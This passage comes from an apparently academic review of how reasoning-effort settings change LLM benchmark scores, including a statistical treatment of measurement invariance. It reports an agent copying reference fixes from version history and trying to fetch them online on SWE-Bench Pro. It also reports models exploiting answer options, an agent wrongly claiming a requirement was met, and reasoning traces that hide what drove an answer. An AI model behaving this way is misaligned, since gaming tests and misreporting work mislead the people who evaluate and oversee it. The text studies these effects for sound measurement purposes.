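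Some software also makes the model answer when its budget runs out, as Qwen3's does. If c is the completion rate, a the accuracy among completed answers and h the accuracy of the forced answers, the formula becomes

accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

With four options and blind guessing, h is 0.25, and the score in the first example rises from 72% to 77%. A tester can therefore change a reasoning score by five percentage points just by changing what happens when the model reaches the limit, even with the same model and budget.

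The experiments above also differ in how they handle replies with no readable answer. Schmidt marked them wrong, whereas Preet and colleagues first asked the model again. Fox and colleagues treated an unreadable reply from one of their note-checking methods as a decision not to flag the note, which is correct when the note is complete.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Output limits became a subject of public argument in 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They compared thinking models with non-thinking counterparts on puzzles that they made harder step by step. The non-thinking models did better on easy puzzles, the thinking models did better on moderately hard ones, and both failed completely on the hardest.

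The comparison matched the amount of computation that the two kinds of model used, which addresses a different question from switching reasoning on. If a model uses 500 tokens for a direct answer and 5,000 for a reasoned one, matching computation gives it ten direct attempts for every reasoned one. The result then also depends on how the tester combines the ten answers. Reasoning can raise the score of a single attempt and still be a less effective use of 5,000 tokens than ten direct attempts.

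A reply published under the names Opus and Lawsen argued that many of the failures had causes other than poor reasoning. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the reply cited limits on how much text a model can handle, ambiguous instructions, and puzzles whose solutions are longer than the model's maximum output.

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, makes the last of these objections easy to check. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Srivastava and colleagues estimate about 12 tokens for each move that a model writes down, so the answer needs roughly

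12 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens.

Writing out the solution takes 3,060 tokens for eight disks and 49,140 for twelve. A model with an output limit of 32,000 tokens can't write out the twelve-disk solution, whatever its reasoning ability, so its completion rate is zero in either mode. With eleven disks, the solution takes 24,564 tokens, which leaves only about 7,400 for reasoning. A thinking model could then run out of tokens on a puzzle that a non-thinking model has enough tokens to finish.

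BeyondBench avoids most of these cases by shrinking any problem whose expected length exceeds 85% of a model's output limit. With a 32,000-token limit, it uses at most eight disks. But models with different limits may face problems of different sizes, which makes their scores harder to compare.

Output limits don't explain every failure. Most open models in BeyondBench solve the puzzle with three to five disks and fail with six or more, though six disks take only 63 moves, or about 756 tokens, well within the output limits. Srivastava and colleagues also report two attempts at the seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves. Qwen3-4B made its first illegal move at step 23, and the thinking version went wrong after step 89, when it stopped to look for a better route and lost track of the disks. The full replies were 1,847 and 6,892 tokens long, respectively.

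The exact step numbers are somewhat doubtful, because the fifth-smallest disk leaves its starting peg at move 16 in the shortest solution, but the paper describes it as still there just before the error at step 23. Even so, both attempts ended in a wrong answer well short of any usual output limit. Both also scored zero, so the scores would not show any difference in how far the models got.

A model's score can suddenly fall to zero even if its reasoning hasn't broken down. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect six-disk solution, which takes 63 moves, is 0.99⁶³, or about 53%. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, so the same reliability on each move gives a chance of about 0.003%. The original paper and the reply could therefore both be partly right, because some long puzzles were impossible to answer within the limit and models also make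 real mistakes on puzzles that fit.

### Why one correction can't convert the scores

The gain from reasoning varies, as the next table shows, so adding a single number to a direct-answer score would not reliably estimate the reasoning score. The fourth column gives the gain as a share of the mistakes the model made at the lower setting, since a model near 100% can gain only a few points.

| Model and questions | Change of setting | Gain in points | Mistakes removed | Larger than run-to-run noise? |
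|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ten mixed datasets | off to medium | 12.74 | 33% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, nine of those datasets | off to medium | 2.10 | 7% | probably |
| Claude Opus 4.6, actuarial science | off to on | 13 | 87% | yes |
| GPT-5-nano, easy generated problems | minimal to high | 44 | 92% | yes, but tools may have contributed |
| GPT-5, ten mixed datasets | low to medium | 0.48 | 2% | no |
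| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web research | low to high | 4.5 | 9% | uncertain |
| GPT-5, web research | low to high | −1.5 | none | no |

Adding a fixed number of points to predict a model's score fails. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 7.42 points on average, and adding that average would leave GPT-5.4's predicted score more than five points too low and Claude's more than five points too high. Removing a fixed share of the mistakes would keep every predicted score below 100%, but it fails too, because the share was 33% for one model and 7% for the other.

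A separate correction for each model would still be too simple, because the gain from reasoning also depends on the prompt, the budget and the questions. In Fox and colleagues' experiment, one model gained 0.123 with one prompt and 0.013 with another. Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from a budget of 1,024 tokens and two points from a larger one. A total gain can also combine questions that a model gets right only with reasoning and questions that it gets right only without it, and a new benchmark may contain the two kinds in different proportions. A tester could find the right correction for a particular model, prompt, budget and set of questions only by running the model in both modes, which would make the correction unnecessary.

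## Evidence from individual questions and recorded behaviour

A model can get the same total score in two reasoning modes while answering different questions correctly, as in the hypothetical test of recall questions and sums. Comparing the answers question by question reveals these differences, and logs of the model's actions can show whether it reached its answers differently.

### Gained and lost questions

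The gained set contains the questions the model solves only at the higher effort level, and the lost set contains those it solves only at the lower one. Their sizes are the g and l in McNemar's test.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) works out these sets for eight models on four benchmarks. One of the models, Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, answered each GPQA Diamond question four times at each effort level. A question counted as solved if at least one answer was right. Inkling solved 16 more questions in total at medium effort than at low effort, but missed five that it had solved at low effort, so it must have solved 21 new ones.

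Medium effort didn't necessarily make those five questions harder. Suppose Inkling guesses blindly among four options at both levels. The chance that all four guesses are wrong is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, so the chance of solving a question at low effort and then losing it at medium is

(1 − 0.32) × 0.32 ≈ 0.22.

Twenty-three such questions would produce five losses on average, even if effort had no effect on any of them.

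Chance matters even more for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, for example by running commands. Sun and colleagues could afford only one run of each agent task at each effort level. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol (a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6) solved 76 at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it solved five tasks it had failed at high, and failed eight it had solved. If effort made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than half the time.

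Sun and colleagues checked their results against repeated runs using published data from DeepSWE, which has 113 software tasks and four runs of each task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. All five models they examined still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh. But they caution that these reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, so they don't claim that higher effort makes particular tasks harder.

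Switching reasoning on can also change which questions a model solves. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compared Qwen3-32B's two modes on HiToM, a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In HiToM's stories, people move an object around while others are out of the room. On the simplest questions, which ask where the object really is, the model got 233 of 240 right in both modes. On the hardest, which ask what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on, it solved 107 with reasoning on and 97 with it off. Only 58 questions were solved in both modes, so the model solved 49 only with reasoning on and 39 only with it off. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would share about 43 questions by chance, so an overlap of 58 is fairly small.

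The researchers ran the model at temperature 0, but almost any change to the input might flip a model's answer to a question it can barely do. A second run with reasoning off and slightly different wording would show how many of the 88 changes can be explained without reasoning.

### Gains and losses by type of question

If the lost questions had something in common, chance would be a less likely explanation. *BrainBench* sorts 100 brainteasers into 20 types, with five questions in each. One question asks whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a rental car. (The car has to get there too.) Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. The changes within types were much larger, as this selection from *BrainBench* shows:

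| What the question requires | GPT-5.4, change in points | Claude Opus 4.6, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a request or sarcasm | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Noticing that the question contains its own answer | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| Reading the scope of a word correctly | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Avoiding mistakes about everyday physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |
| Following nested negations | −13.3 | 0.0 |

The paper describes ten runs per question, but its totals are based on 300 responses per model, or three per question. Each type then has only 15 responses, so each response is worth 6.7 points. A single question that changed from right to wrong in all three runs would account for Claude's entire 20-point drop. The losses also differ between the models, and GPT-5.4 gained on the type where Claude lost most. The first two rows are better evidence because both models improved considerably on both types.

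*BrainBench* attributes the losses to overthinking, in which a model reaches a correct answer first and then reasons its way to a wrong one. That may happen, but the scores alone don't show whether overthinking or a few unlucky responses caused the losses.

### Finding the fix instead of writing it

In the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, an agent receives a real bug report and the project's code, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. In the original version, the agent can also read the project's version history. That history can include the reference fix, which is the change the project's programmers made to fix the bug.

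Sun and colleagues ran 44 of these tasks once at each effort level. GPT-5.6 Sol read the reference fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. The researchers then built a corrected version that removes the history and blocks network access except to approved sources of software packages. At xhigh, the model solved 77.3% of the tasks in the original version and 59.1% in the corrected one. It solved eight tasks only in the original version and none only in the corrected one, a split that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

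At low effort the two versions gave similar scores, 61.4% and 59.1%. Raising the effort from low to xhigh therefore added 15.9 points in the original version and nothing in the corrected one. The table gives the same comparison for all eight models, from the lowest effort level with reasoning on to the highest level tested:

| Model | Change in points, original version | Change in points, corrected version |
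|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +15.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +15.9 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +45.5 | +9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.0 | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | +4.5 | −11.4 |
| Inkling | +47.7 | +29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | +27.3 | +15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +25.0 | +18.2 |

Each task is worth 2.3 points, so the measured gain for any single model is imprecise, and GPT-5.6 Sol's measured gain of zero is compatible with a moderate true gain. But all eight models gained less in the corrected version, and the average gain fell from 25.9 points to 8.2.

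Copied fixes may not account for the whole fall. Blocking the network also stops an agent from looking up documentation, which a programmer would normally do. The benchmark also counts a successful run as a failure if it costs more than $5. That rule could penalize high effort more when the agent has no fix to copy and must work longer.

An agent can also read the fix without needing it. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 33 of the 44 tasks at xhigh, but only eight tasks went from solved to unsolved in the corrected version. On one task, the model at xhigh wrote its own solution, then found the reference fix, copied it over its work and checked that the files matched. With reasoning off, it solved the same task without looking at the fix, for $0.19 instead of $1.00. The 18.2-point drop is therefore a better estimate of how much the score depended on the history than the 75.0% of tasks on which the model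 read the fix.

Those 18.2 points don't belong in the score if the benchmark is meant to measure the ability to diagnose and repair faults, because they came from finding the answer rather than solving the task. Someone who only wants the code to work could reasonably count searching the history as part of the job. But a new fault has no reference fix, so the corrected score is a better guide to how the model will do on new work. The history inflated the xhigh score by 18.2 points and the low score by only 2.3, so it also distorted the comparison between the two settings.

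With the history removed in the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to find the fix online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh. Network restrictions blocked these attempts.

### Longer runs and more checking

Higher effort also makes agents work longer on tasks they can already do. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, its average run grew from 14.7 model calls at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh, and the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

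Switching reasoning off can also lengthen a run. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The agent apparently needed more steps because it wasn't reasoning within each call. Similarly, Qwen3 models write more of their working in the visible answer when reasoning is off.

To find out what agents did with the extra steps, Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the actions and statements in a sample of runs. The share of labelled text spent evaluating the work changed the most, so longer runs alone don't explain the increase in checking. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more at the highest level, on tasks they solved at both levels and on tasks they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it solved both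 times and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed both times.

More checking doesn't help if the agent checks the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench task about inserting DNA, GPT-5.6 Sol passed at low effort but failed at its highest effort. In the failed run, the model reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's test showed that it didn't.

### Working backwards from the options

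On a multiple-choice test, a model can use the options as well as the question. Suppose a question asks which number satisfies x³ + x = 30 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model can try each option and find that 3 works, because 27 + 3 = 30, without knowing how to solve the equation.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from options. A model that solves a share f of the questions without options, and guesses among k options on the rest, should score f + (1 − f)/k. Any score above that comes from information in the options:

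exploitation = multiple-choice score − [f + (1 − f)/k].

If a model solves 70% of the questions without options and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is 70 + 30/4 = 77.5%. If it actually scores 85%, the extra 7.5 points are counted as exploitation of the options. Across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do significantly better than they did without options. When models saw the options only after reasoning, multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for performance without options. This procedure fully separates reasoning from the options only for models without trained reasoning, because models with trained reasoning reason again once the options appear.

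In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, options had the opposite effect on reasoning models. Removing them from HiToM raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%. It also changed which of Qwen3-8B's modes did better:

| Qwen3-8B on HiToM | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Reasoning off | 55.7% | 51.0% |

The researchers read the reasoning and found that models given options often worked backwards, picking one and then looking for a way to justify it. Without options, the same model followed the story step by step. They conclude that options encourage a matching shortcut, which in this case leads to wrong answers.

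Another possible explanation is the output limit. The study's standard limit was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at that length. Some of them may be replies that the limit cut off. If a long list of options makes a model reason for longer, removing the list would let it finish more often, whether or not it had been matching options. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score with options rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which is consistent with either explanation.

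A further experiment shows that removing options can also change the question. Models reasoned without seeing the options and then chose from the list. This helped on HiToM, where the answer is a place named in the story, but not on two tests with more open questions, such as why one child smiles at another. Such questions have many sensible answers, and the model's answer was often not on the list.

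Reasoning doesn't always help a model exploit answer options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the options from legal questions without the questions. When the prompt made one model reason, its replies grew from 4 tokens to 619, but its accuracy rose only from 34.3% to 38.8%, which is within the range of chance. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,363 tokens per item and did no better than guessing. This doesn't contradict Raman and colleagues, because trying each option in the equation above works only if the model can see the equation.

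### When a different method changes the construct

Different methods can draw on the same ability. If one student solves a quadratic equation by factoring and another uses the formula, few teachers would say they took different tests. A model that checks its work more at high effort is arguably using more of the ability that a coding benchmark is meant to measure, because careful programmers also check their work.

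A better criterion is whether the method would still work on the tasks the score is meant to predict. Checking its work would still help a model with a bug that nobody has fixed yet, but there would be no reference fix to copy. Trying each option would help on another multiple-choice exam but not with a customer's open question. By this criterion, the extra checking on SWE-Bench Pro is compatible with the benchmark still measuring the same construct. The copied fixes are a reason to doubt that it does, unless the construct includes finding existing solutions.

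The gained and lost sets are weaker evidence because a model with a single ability will lose some questions by chance. Even losses that persist could come from a side effect, such as an output limit that cuts off long replies.

### What a written trace can show

The evidence about copied fixes comes from logged commands, which record what the agent did. The evidence about option matching comes partly from the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, and a trace may leave out whatever determined the answer.

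*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) took questions that models could answer correctly and added "I think the answer is X.", where X was a wrong answer. The models often switched to X. For 109 cases on knowledge questions, the researchers searched the written reasoning for words that might refer to the suggestion. The search flagged two cases, and neither actually mentioned it. A keyword search can miss unusual wording, but someone reading the reasoning would rarely have learned why the answer changed.

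The same experiment shows how to detect a change of process without relying on the reasoning trace. In one version of the Tulu model, reasoning before answering cut the rate of switching from 90% to 1% on arithmetic questions, but only from 96% to 65% on knowledge questions. Reasoning evidently made the model much less dependent on the suggestion in arithmetic, where it could derive the answer itself.

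*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal activations of nine open models to estimate when each had committed to an answer, and found that the written reasoning trace often continued past that point. The extra text could look like careful checking. The estimates are approximate because the method can miss answers that a model represents in more complicated ways. The steps in a trace may also be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) argues that if invalid traces often accompany correct answers, a trace's properties are not straightforward evidence of how the model reasoned.

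*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that traces tend to be faithful (that is, they reflect what the model relied on) when the model needs them to perform well. A trace of a long calculation is therefore probably better evidence than one that leads up to a remembered fact. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which the traces of three reasoning models were much more faithful than those of comparable models without trained reasoning, although the study tested only suggested answers on MMLU. If that result holds more widely, traces from two modes are not equally reliable, and a model might mention the options only in its reasoning mode even though it relied on them in both.

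Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces can be unfaithful, but rather than ignore them, they propose measuring this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. In the cafeteria sum from Wei and colleagues, a researcher could change "3 apples left" to "4 apples left" before the model adds 6. If the answer becomes 10, the model used that step. If it stays at 9, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the error without mentioning it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) cites earlier work in which models did correct errors silently.

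### Evidence that would decide

To find out whether higher effort makes some questions harder, a tester would need to know how much results vary by chance. The tester could run the model several times at low effort, divide the runs into two groups and count the questions solved in one group but not in the other. If the number solved at low effort but not at high effort is clearly larger, and the same questions turn up in a fresh set of runs, chance is no longer a good explanation.

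A tester can check whether a mode relies on a shortcut by running both modes with the shortcut available and with it blocked. Sun and colleagues' two versions of SWE-Bench Pro come close to this design, and repeated runs without the $5 limit would make the result more reliable. A test of option matching would need an output limit high enough for nearly every reply to finish. If reasoning models still did much better without options, cut-off replies could no longer explain the difference.

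These experiments can show that a model used a different method, but not whether the scores mean the same thing. One way to check is to see whether models with equal scores do equally well on new tasks that have no answer options or published fix. The same approach is used for students who had extra time, by comparing their later work with that of students who had equal scores. If models that scored well with a shortcut available do worse on the new tasks than other models with the same scores, their scores overstated the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Formal tests of measurement invariance address the same question using the pattern of answers across many models.

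## Statistical models that test whether modes measure the same ability

If reasoning only makes a model better at what a benchmark measures, its scores with and without reasoning measure the same ability. Specialists in human testing check such claims with item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict each answer from the test taker's ability and the properties of the question. AI researchers have begun to apply item response theory to benchmark results. No published study seems to use it to compare the same language models with reasoning on and off, although some work comes close.

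### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A percentage score counts every question equally, but two questions that the same share of models answer correctly may not be equally informative, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out. The two-parameter model of item response theory gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

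Here θ is the ability of the test taker, which is a configuration (a model together with its reasoning setting). The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability. On a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, configurations with abilities of −1 and +1 have chances of 27% and 73%. With a discrimination of 0.1, the chances are 48% and 52%, so the question hardly separates them.

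The formula is easier to use in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. A chance of 50% is 0 logits and a chance of 73% is 1 logit. On this scale

logit P = a(θ − b),

so each unit of ability adds a logits to the result. A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success from guessing.

### When two modes share a scale

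A benchmark has measurement invariance across modes if the mode affects the answers only through ability:

P(correct on q | θ, m) = P(correct on q | θ), for every question q, ability θ and mode m.

In the two-parameter model, this means each question has the same a and b in both modes. If either differs between modes, the question has differential item functioning (DIF). *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) defines DIF as unequal chances of a correct answer for members of different groups who have the same ability.

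Invariance allows reasoning to raise a model's ability. Suppose it raises ability by d. Then

a((θ + d) − b) = a(θ − (b − d)).

The left side describes a more able model, and the right side describes a model of unchanged ability facing questions that are all easier by d. Both predict the same right and wrong answers, so an invariance test can detect only questions whose difficulty changes relative to the others. Whether a uniform improvement counts as ability or as easier conditions depends on what the test is meant to measure, as it does for accommodations in human testing.

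### Why unequal gains are not enough

Suppose that reasoning raises a model's score on arithmetic questions from 40% to 90% and its score on recall questions from 70% to 72%. If the questions within each group are alike, the gains in logits are

arithmetic: 2.197 − (−0.405) ≈ 2.60

recall: 0.944 − 0.847 ≈ 0.10.

Under the Rasch model, a rise in ability would add the same number of logits to both groups of questions, so gains of 2.6 logits on arithmetic and 0.1 on recall would break invariance. Under the two-parameter model, a single rise in ability can explain both gains, provided that the arithmetic questions discriminate about 27 times as sharply as the recall questions. For example, a rise of 1.3 would produce these gains if the arithmetic questions had a discrimination of 2 and the recall questions 0.075.

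That is an extreme ratio, but the model's two scores can't rule it out. A tester could check it with a group of models that all answer directly. If the recall questions separate strong models from weak ones in that group, their discrimination isn't close to zero and the explanation fails. The gains also depend on the statistical model. If every question has four options and the tester allows for a 25% chance of guessing correctly, the gains become 3.26 and 0.11 logits.

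### Comparing models with equal scores

A stronger test compares a weaker model that reasons with a stronger model that answers directly, choosing two that have the same total score. With 50 questions of each kind, the model in the example gets 55 right directly and 81 with reasoning. Suppose a stronger model gets 81 without reasoning. Here are two ways it could do so:

| Configuration | Arithmetic, of 50 | Recall, of 50 | Total |
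|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, reasoning on | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| Stronger model answering directly, same profile | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| Stronger model answering directly, different profile | 36 | 45 | 81 |

Under the invariant two-parameter model, the expected total always rises with ability. Two configurations with the same expected total must therefore have the same ability, and so the same chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the discriminations are. If the stronger model has the same profile, the results are consistent with invariance, even though the weaker model's gains were very uneven. The different profile would be evidence against invariance, because the odds of getting an arithmetic question right would be 9 to 1 for the weaker model and about 2.6 to 1 for the stronger one, a ratio of 3.5, or 1.25 logits.

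Comparing one pair of models gives weak evidence, because the stronger model may have had more history text in its training data. Even two models that both answer directly can have the same total score but different score profiles. A tester therefore needs many pairs that differ in mode, and also pairs that share a mode, to show how much profiles vary without a mode difference.

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure extends the comparison to many test takers. It sorts them into bands by total score, compares the two groups' odds within each band, and combines the results into one odds ratio for the question. Another method fits an item response model twice, once with common question parameters and once with parameters that can differ between the groups. It then computes

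G² = 2 ln(L_separate / L_common),

where each L is the likelihood of the observed answers under that fit. A large G² is evidence against common parameters. Neither method identifies the behaviour behind a difference.

Matching models on the total score can make one kind of question look harder for the reasoning model when the mode did not affect it. In the different profile, arithmetic is 1.25 logits easier for the reasoning model and recall is 1.25 logits harder. But the total includes both kinds of question, so a difference in one direction forces a difference in the other. Reasoning might instead have made arithmetic 2.5 logits easier and not changed recall. To tell which happened, the tester has to match the models on *anchor* questions that the mode is known not to affect.

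### Translated benchmarks as a template

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used anchors to study translated benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, and a tester could apply much of their design to reasoning modes. They ran 102 language models on 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages and fitted item response models to each language separately. Under the two-parameter model, agreement across languages in how the questions ranked was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 means identical rankings.

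The researchers then used the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors to put each language on the same scale as English. They tested whether each remaining question had become easier or harder in translation, and traced the instability to particular questions rather than to whole languages.

Choosing anchor questions by their stability could mislead when comparing modes instead of languages. If reasoning made three-quarters of the questions easier by the same amount, those questions would keep their order and look stable. With those questions as anchors, the unaffected questions would appear to have become harder. It would be safer to choose anchors for an independent reason, such as that answering them requires recalling only one fact.

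### When a test finds too much

A DIF test can also wrongly flag questions if it treats a benchmark that measures several abilities as a measure of one. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on HarmBench, a safety benchmark. With a single total score, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged 94 of 398 questions at a threshold set for each question separately, where chance would produce about 20. Thirteen remained flagged at a stricter threshold that corrects for the number of tests. When the researchers divided the questions into three groups by the kind of response they call for and scored each group separately, only one question remained flagged at the stricter threshold.

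MMLU may have a similar problem. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted item response models to responses from 1,000 open models. They found that a question's structural complexity relates to its difficulty differently in science and technology than in other subjects. Choosing the top 50 models by total score would miss about 22% of the 50 best at science and technology questions.

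In the invented example, a tester could treat arithmetic and recall as two abilities and conclude that reasoning raises only arithmetic. Every question might then be invariant across modes given the two abilities. The total score would still not measure the same thing in both modes, because an 81 earned with reasoning and an 81 earned by answering directly would reflect different amounts of each ability.

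Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, allowed for many abilities at once, up to 128 in some benchmarks, before looking for questions that favoured particular model families such as Llama or Qwen. They then rescored the models on the half of the questions with the least DIF. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other swapped places, which was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random halves of the same length and similar composition. If modes differ as families do, a one-point lead for a reasoning model over a direct one could depend on which questions the benchmark includes.

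### GIM and its 53 configurations

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) makes the most extensive use of item response theory with reasoning settings. It describes Meta's Grounded Integration Measure, a benchmark of 820 original problems designed to combine several kinds of thinking about widely available knowledge. In one problem, a historian asks about a meeting mentioned in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States introduced in 1963, so the letter is probably a forgery.

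Language models judge the answers, and many answers can earn partial credit. The statistical model therefore predicts a score between 0 and 1 and adjusts for each judge's leniency. Patel and colleagues fitted it to 53 test configurations, nearly all of which were a language model at a particular thinking level. Each configuration has its own ability, but each problem has one difficulty and one discrimination that apply to all 53 configurations.

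Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had an ability of −0.85 with thinking disabled and +0.17 at medium. On a problem with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, these correspond to scores of

1 / (1 + e^0.85) ≈ 30% and 1 / (1 + e^−0.17) ≈ 54%.

About a tenth of GIM's problems have a discrimination of 2.4 or higher. On a problem with discrimination 2.4, the same rise in ability increases the score from 12% to 60%. On one with difficulty 5 and discrimination 1, the score stays below 1%. With shared parameters, the model therefore predicts a specific change on each problem from a single change in ability. These percentages are the centres of the predictions, and actual scores scatter widely around them, which pulls the averages towards 50%.

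Results also varied widely across thinking levels within model families. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.14 at low to 1.06 at high, which moved it from 23rd to 11th on the leaderboard. GPT-5.4 Mini rose by 0.74 between the same levels, but GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.08 from medium to xhigh. Gemma lost 1.02 with thinking off, but only 0.08 at medium thinking when its parameters were stored at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run. Patel and colleagues conclude that the choice of configuration within a family matters at least as much as the choice of family.

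### Failed replies and categories of problem

GIM treats a reply with no usable content as missing instead of wrong. Failure rates ranged from zero to about 13%, and some of the highest were at high thinking levels, where long reasoning is more likely to hit a timeout or length limit. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.3% of attempts at xhigh. Its plain average fell from 62.0% at high to 61.6% at xhigh, but its estimated ability rose from 1.214 to 1.227. Patel and colleagues think the ability estimates rank the two levels correctly, and they found the xhigh answers at least as good wherever both levels produced one. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.05, so a difference of 0.013 doesn't establish which level is better.

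As with accuracy among completed answers, leaving out failed attempts can make a model look better than it is if those attempts would have done worse than the others on the same problem. More attempts fail at high thinking levels, so leaving them out could exaggerate the benefit of reasoning to someone who needs an answer every time.

Patel and colleagues also estimated each configuration's ability separately for seven categories of problem. Most estimates were within a few tenths of the configuration's overall ability. Patel and colleagues attribute this stability to the fact that each problem belongs to 2.8 categories on average. The estimates might vary much more on a benchmark where each problem tests only recall or only arithmetic.

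The ability estimates already account for each problem's difficulty and discrimination, so under invariance a model's ability should rise equally in every category, apart from noise. From low to medium thinking, the average gain was 0.42 on spatial and intuitive problems, 0.37 on quantitative problems and 0.17 on problems about following constraints. From medium to high, the gain was only about 0.12 on spatial and intuitive problems, compared with 0.22 on quantitative problems and 0.21 on constraint problems. If both steps cover the same models, the total gains from low to high are about 0.54 for spatial and intuitive problems, 0.59 for quantitative problems and 0.38 for constraint problems.

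The problems also have finer labels, which show larger differences. The paper's text reports a gain from low to high of 0.81 for temporal reasoning and 0.33 for geography, but one of its charts shows 1.01 and 0.43. In both versions, temporal reasoning gained more than twice as much as geography.

These differences go in the expected direction, but they are only weak evidence that the benchmark isn't fully invariant across thinking levels. A configuration's ability differed by a median of 0.13 between GIM's public and private problems, so some variation between sets of problems is normal. Averaging over models doesn't remove variation caused by which problems a category contains.

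### What shared parameters assume

GIM gives each problem one difficulty and one discrimination for all 53 configurations, which assumes invariance. None of the many checks in its appendices tests whether these parameters differ by thinking mode. When Patel and colleagues refitted the model without one configuration at a time, the omitted configuration's estimated ability moved by at most 0.063. But each refit kept all the other reasoning configurations, so this check would miss any change common to them.

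Their analysis of judges better shows what a test of modes would involve. They fitted the model separately to each of five judges' scores and found that the problem difficulties correlated at 0.91 on average, as did the discriminations. The same comparison between thinking on and thinking off isn't practical with the published configurations, because only four have thinking off and only Gemma 4 31B appears in both modes.

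Shared parameters can conceal a failure of invariance. The three lowest-ranked models on GIM's leaderboard ran without thinking, and the highest-ranked models ran with it. If reasoning helps most with arithmetic, arithmetic problems will sharply separate the top models from the bottom ones, and the fitting procedure will give those problems high discrimination estimates. To avoid this, a tester could estimate discrimination only from models that answer directly, then check whether those estimates predict the gains from reasoning.

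On the leaderboard, Gemma 4 31B with thinking off and Claude Opus 4 at medium thinking have nearly equal abilities (−0.849 and −0.835), which makes them a good pair for a first look. Comparing their scores problem by problem would apply the equal-score test to real data, though a single pair couldn't separate the effect of thinking from other differences between the models.

### Where invariance has failed

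Researchers have found clear failures of invariance between people and language models. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-question questionnaire on five personality traits. In people, answers about one trait rise and fall together, and answers to reversed questions move the opposite way. A question's *loading* is the strength of its link to a trait, and plays much the same role as discrimination.

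The researchers collected 100 completed questionnaires from each model in each of several set-ups, some of which asked the model to play a different person each time. No model's answers reproduced the five groups of questions found in people's answers, so a model's total for extraversion can't be interpreted the way a person's can.

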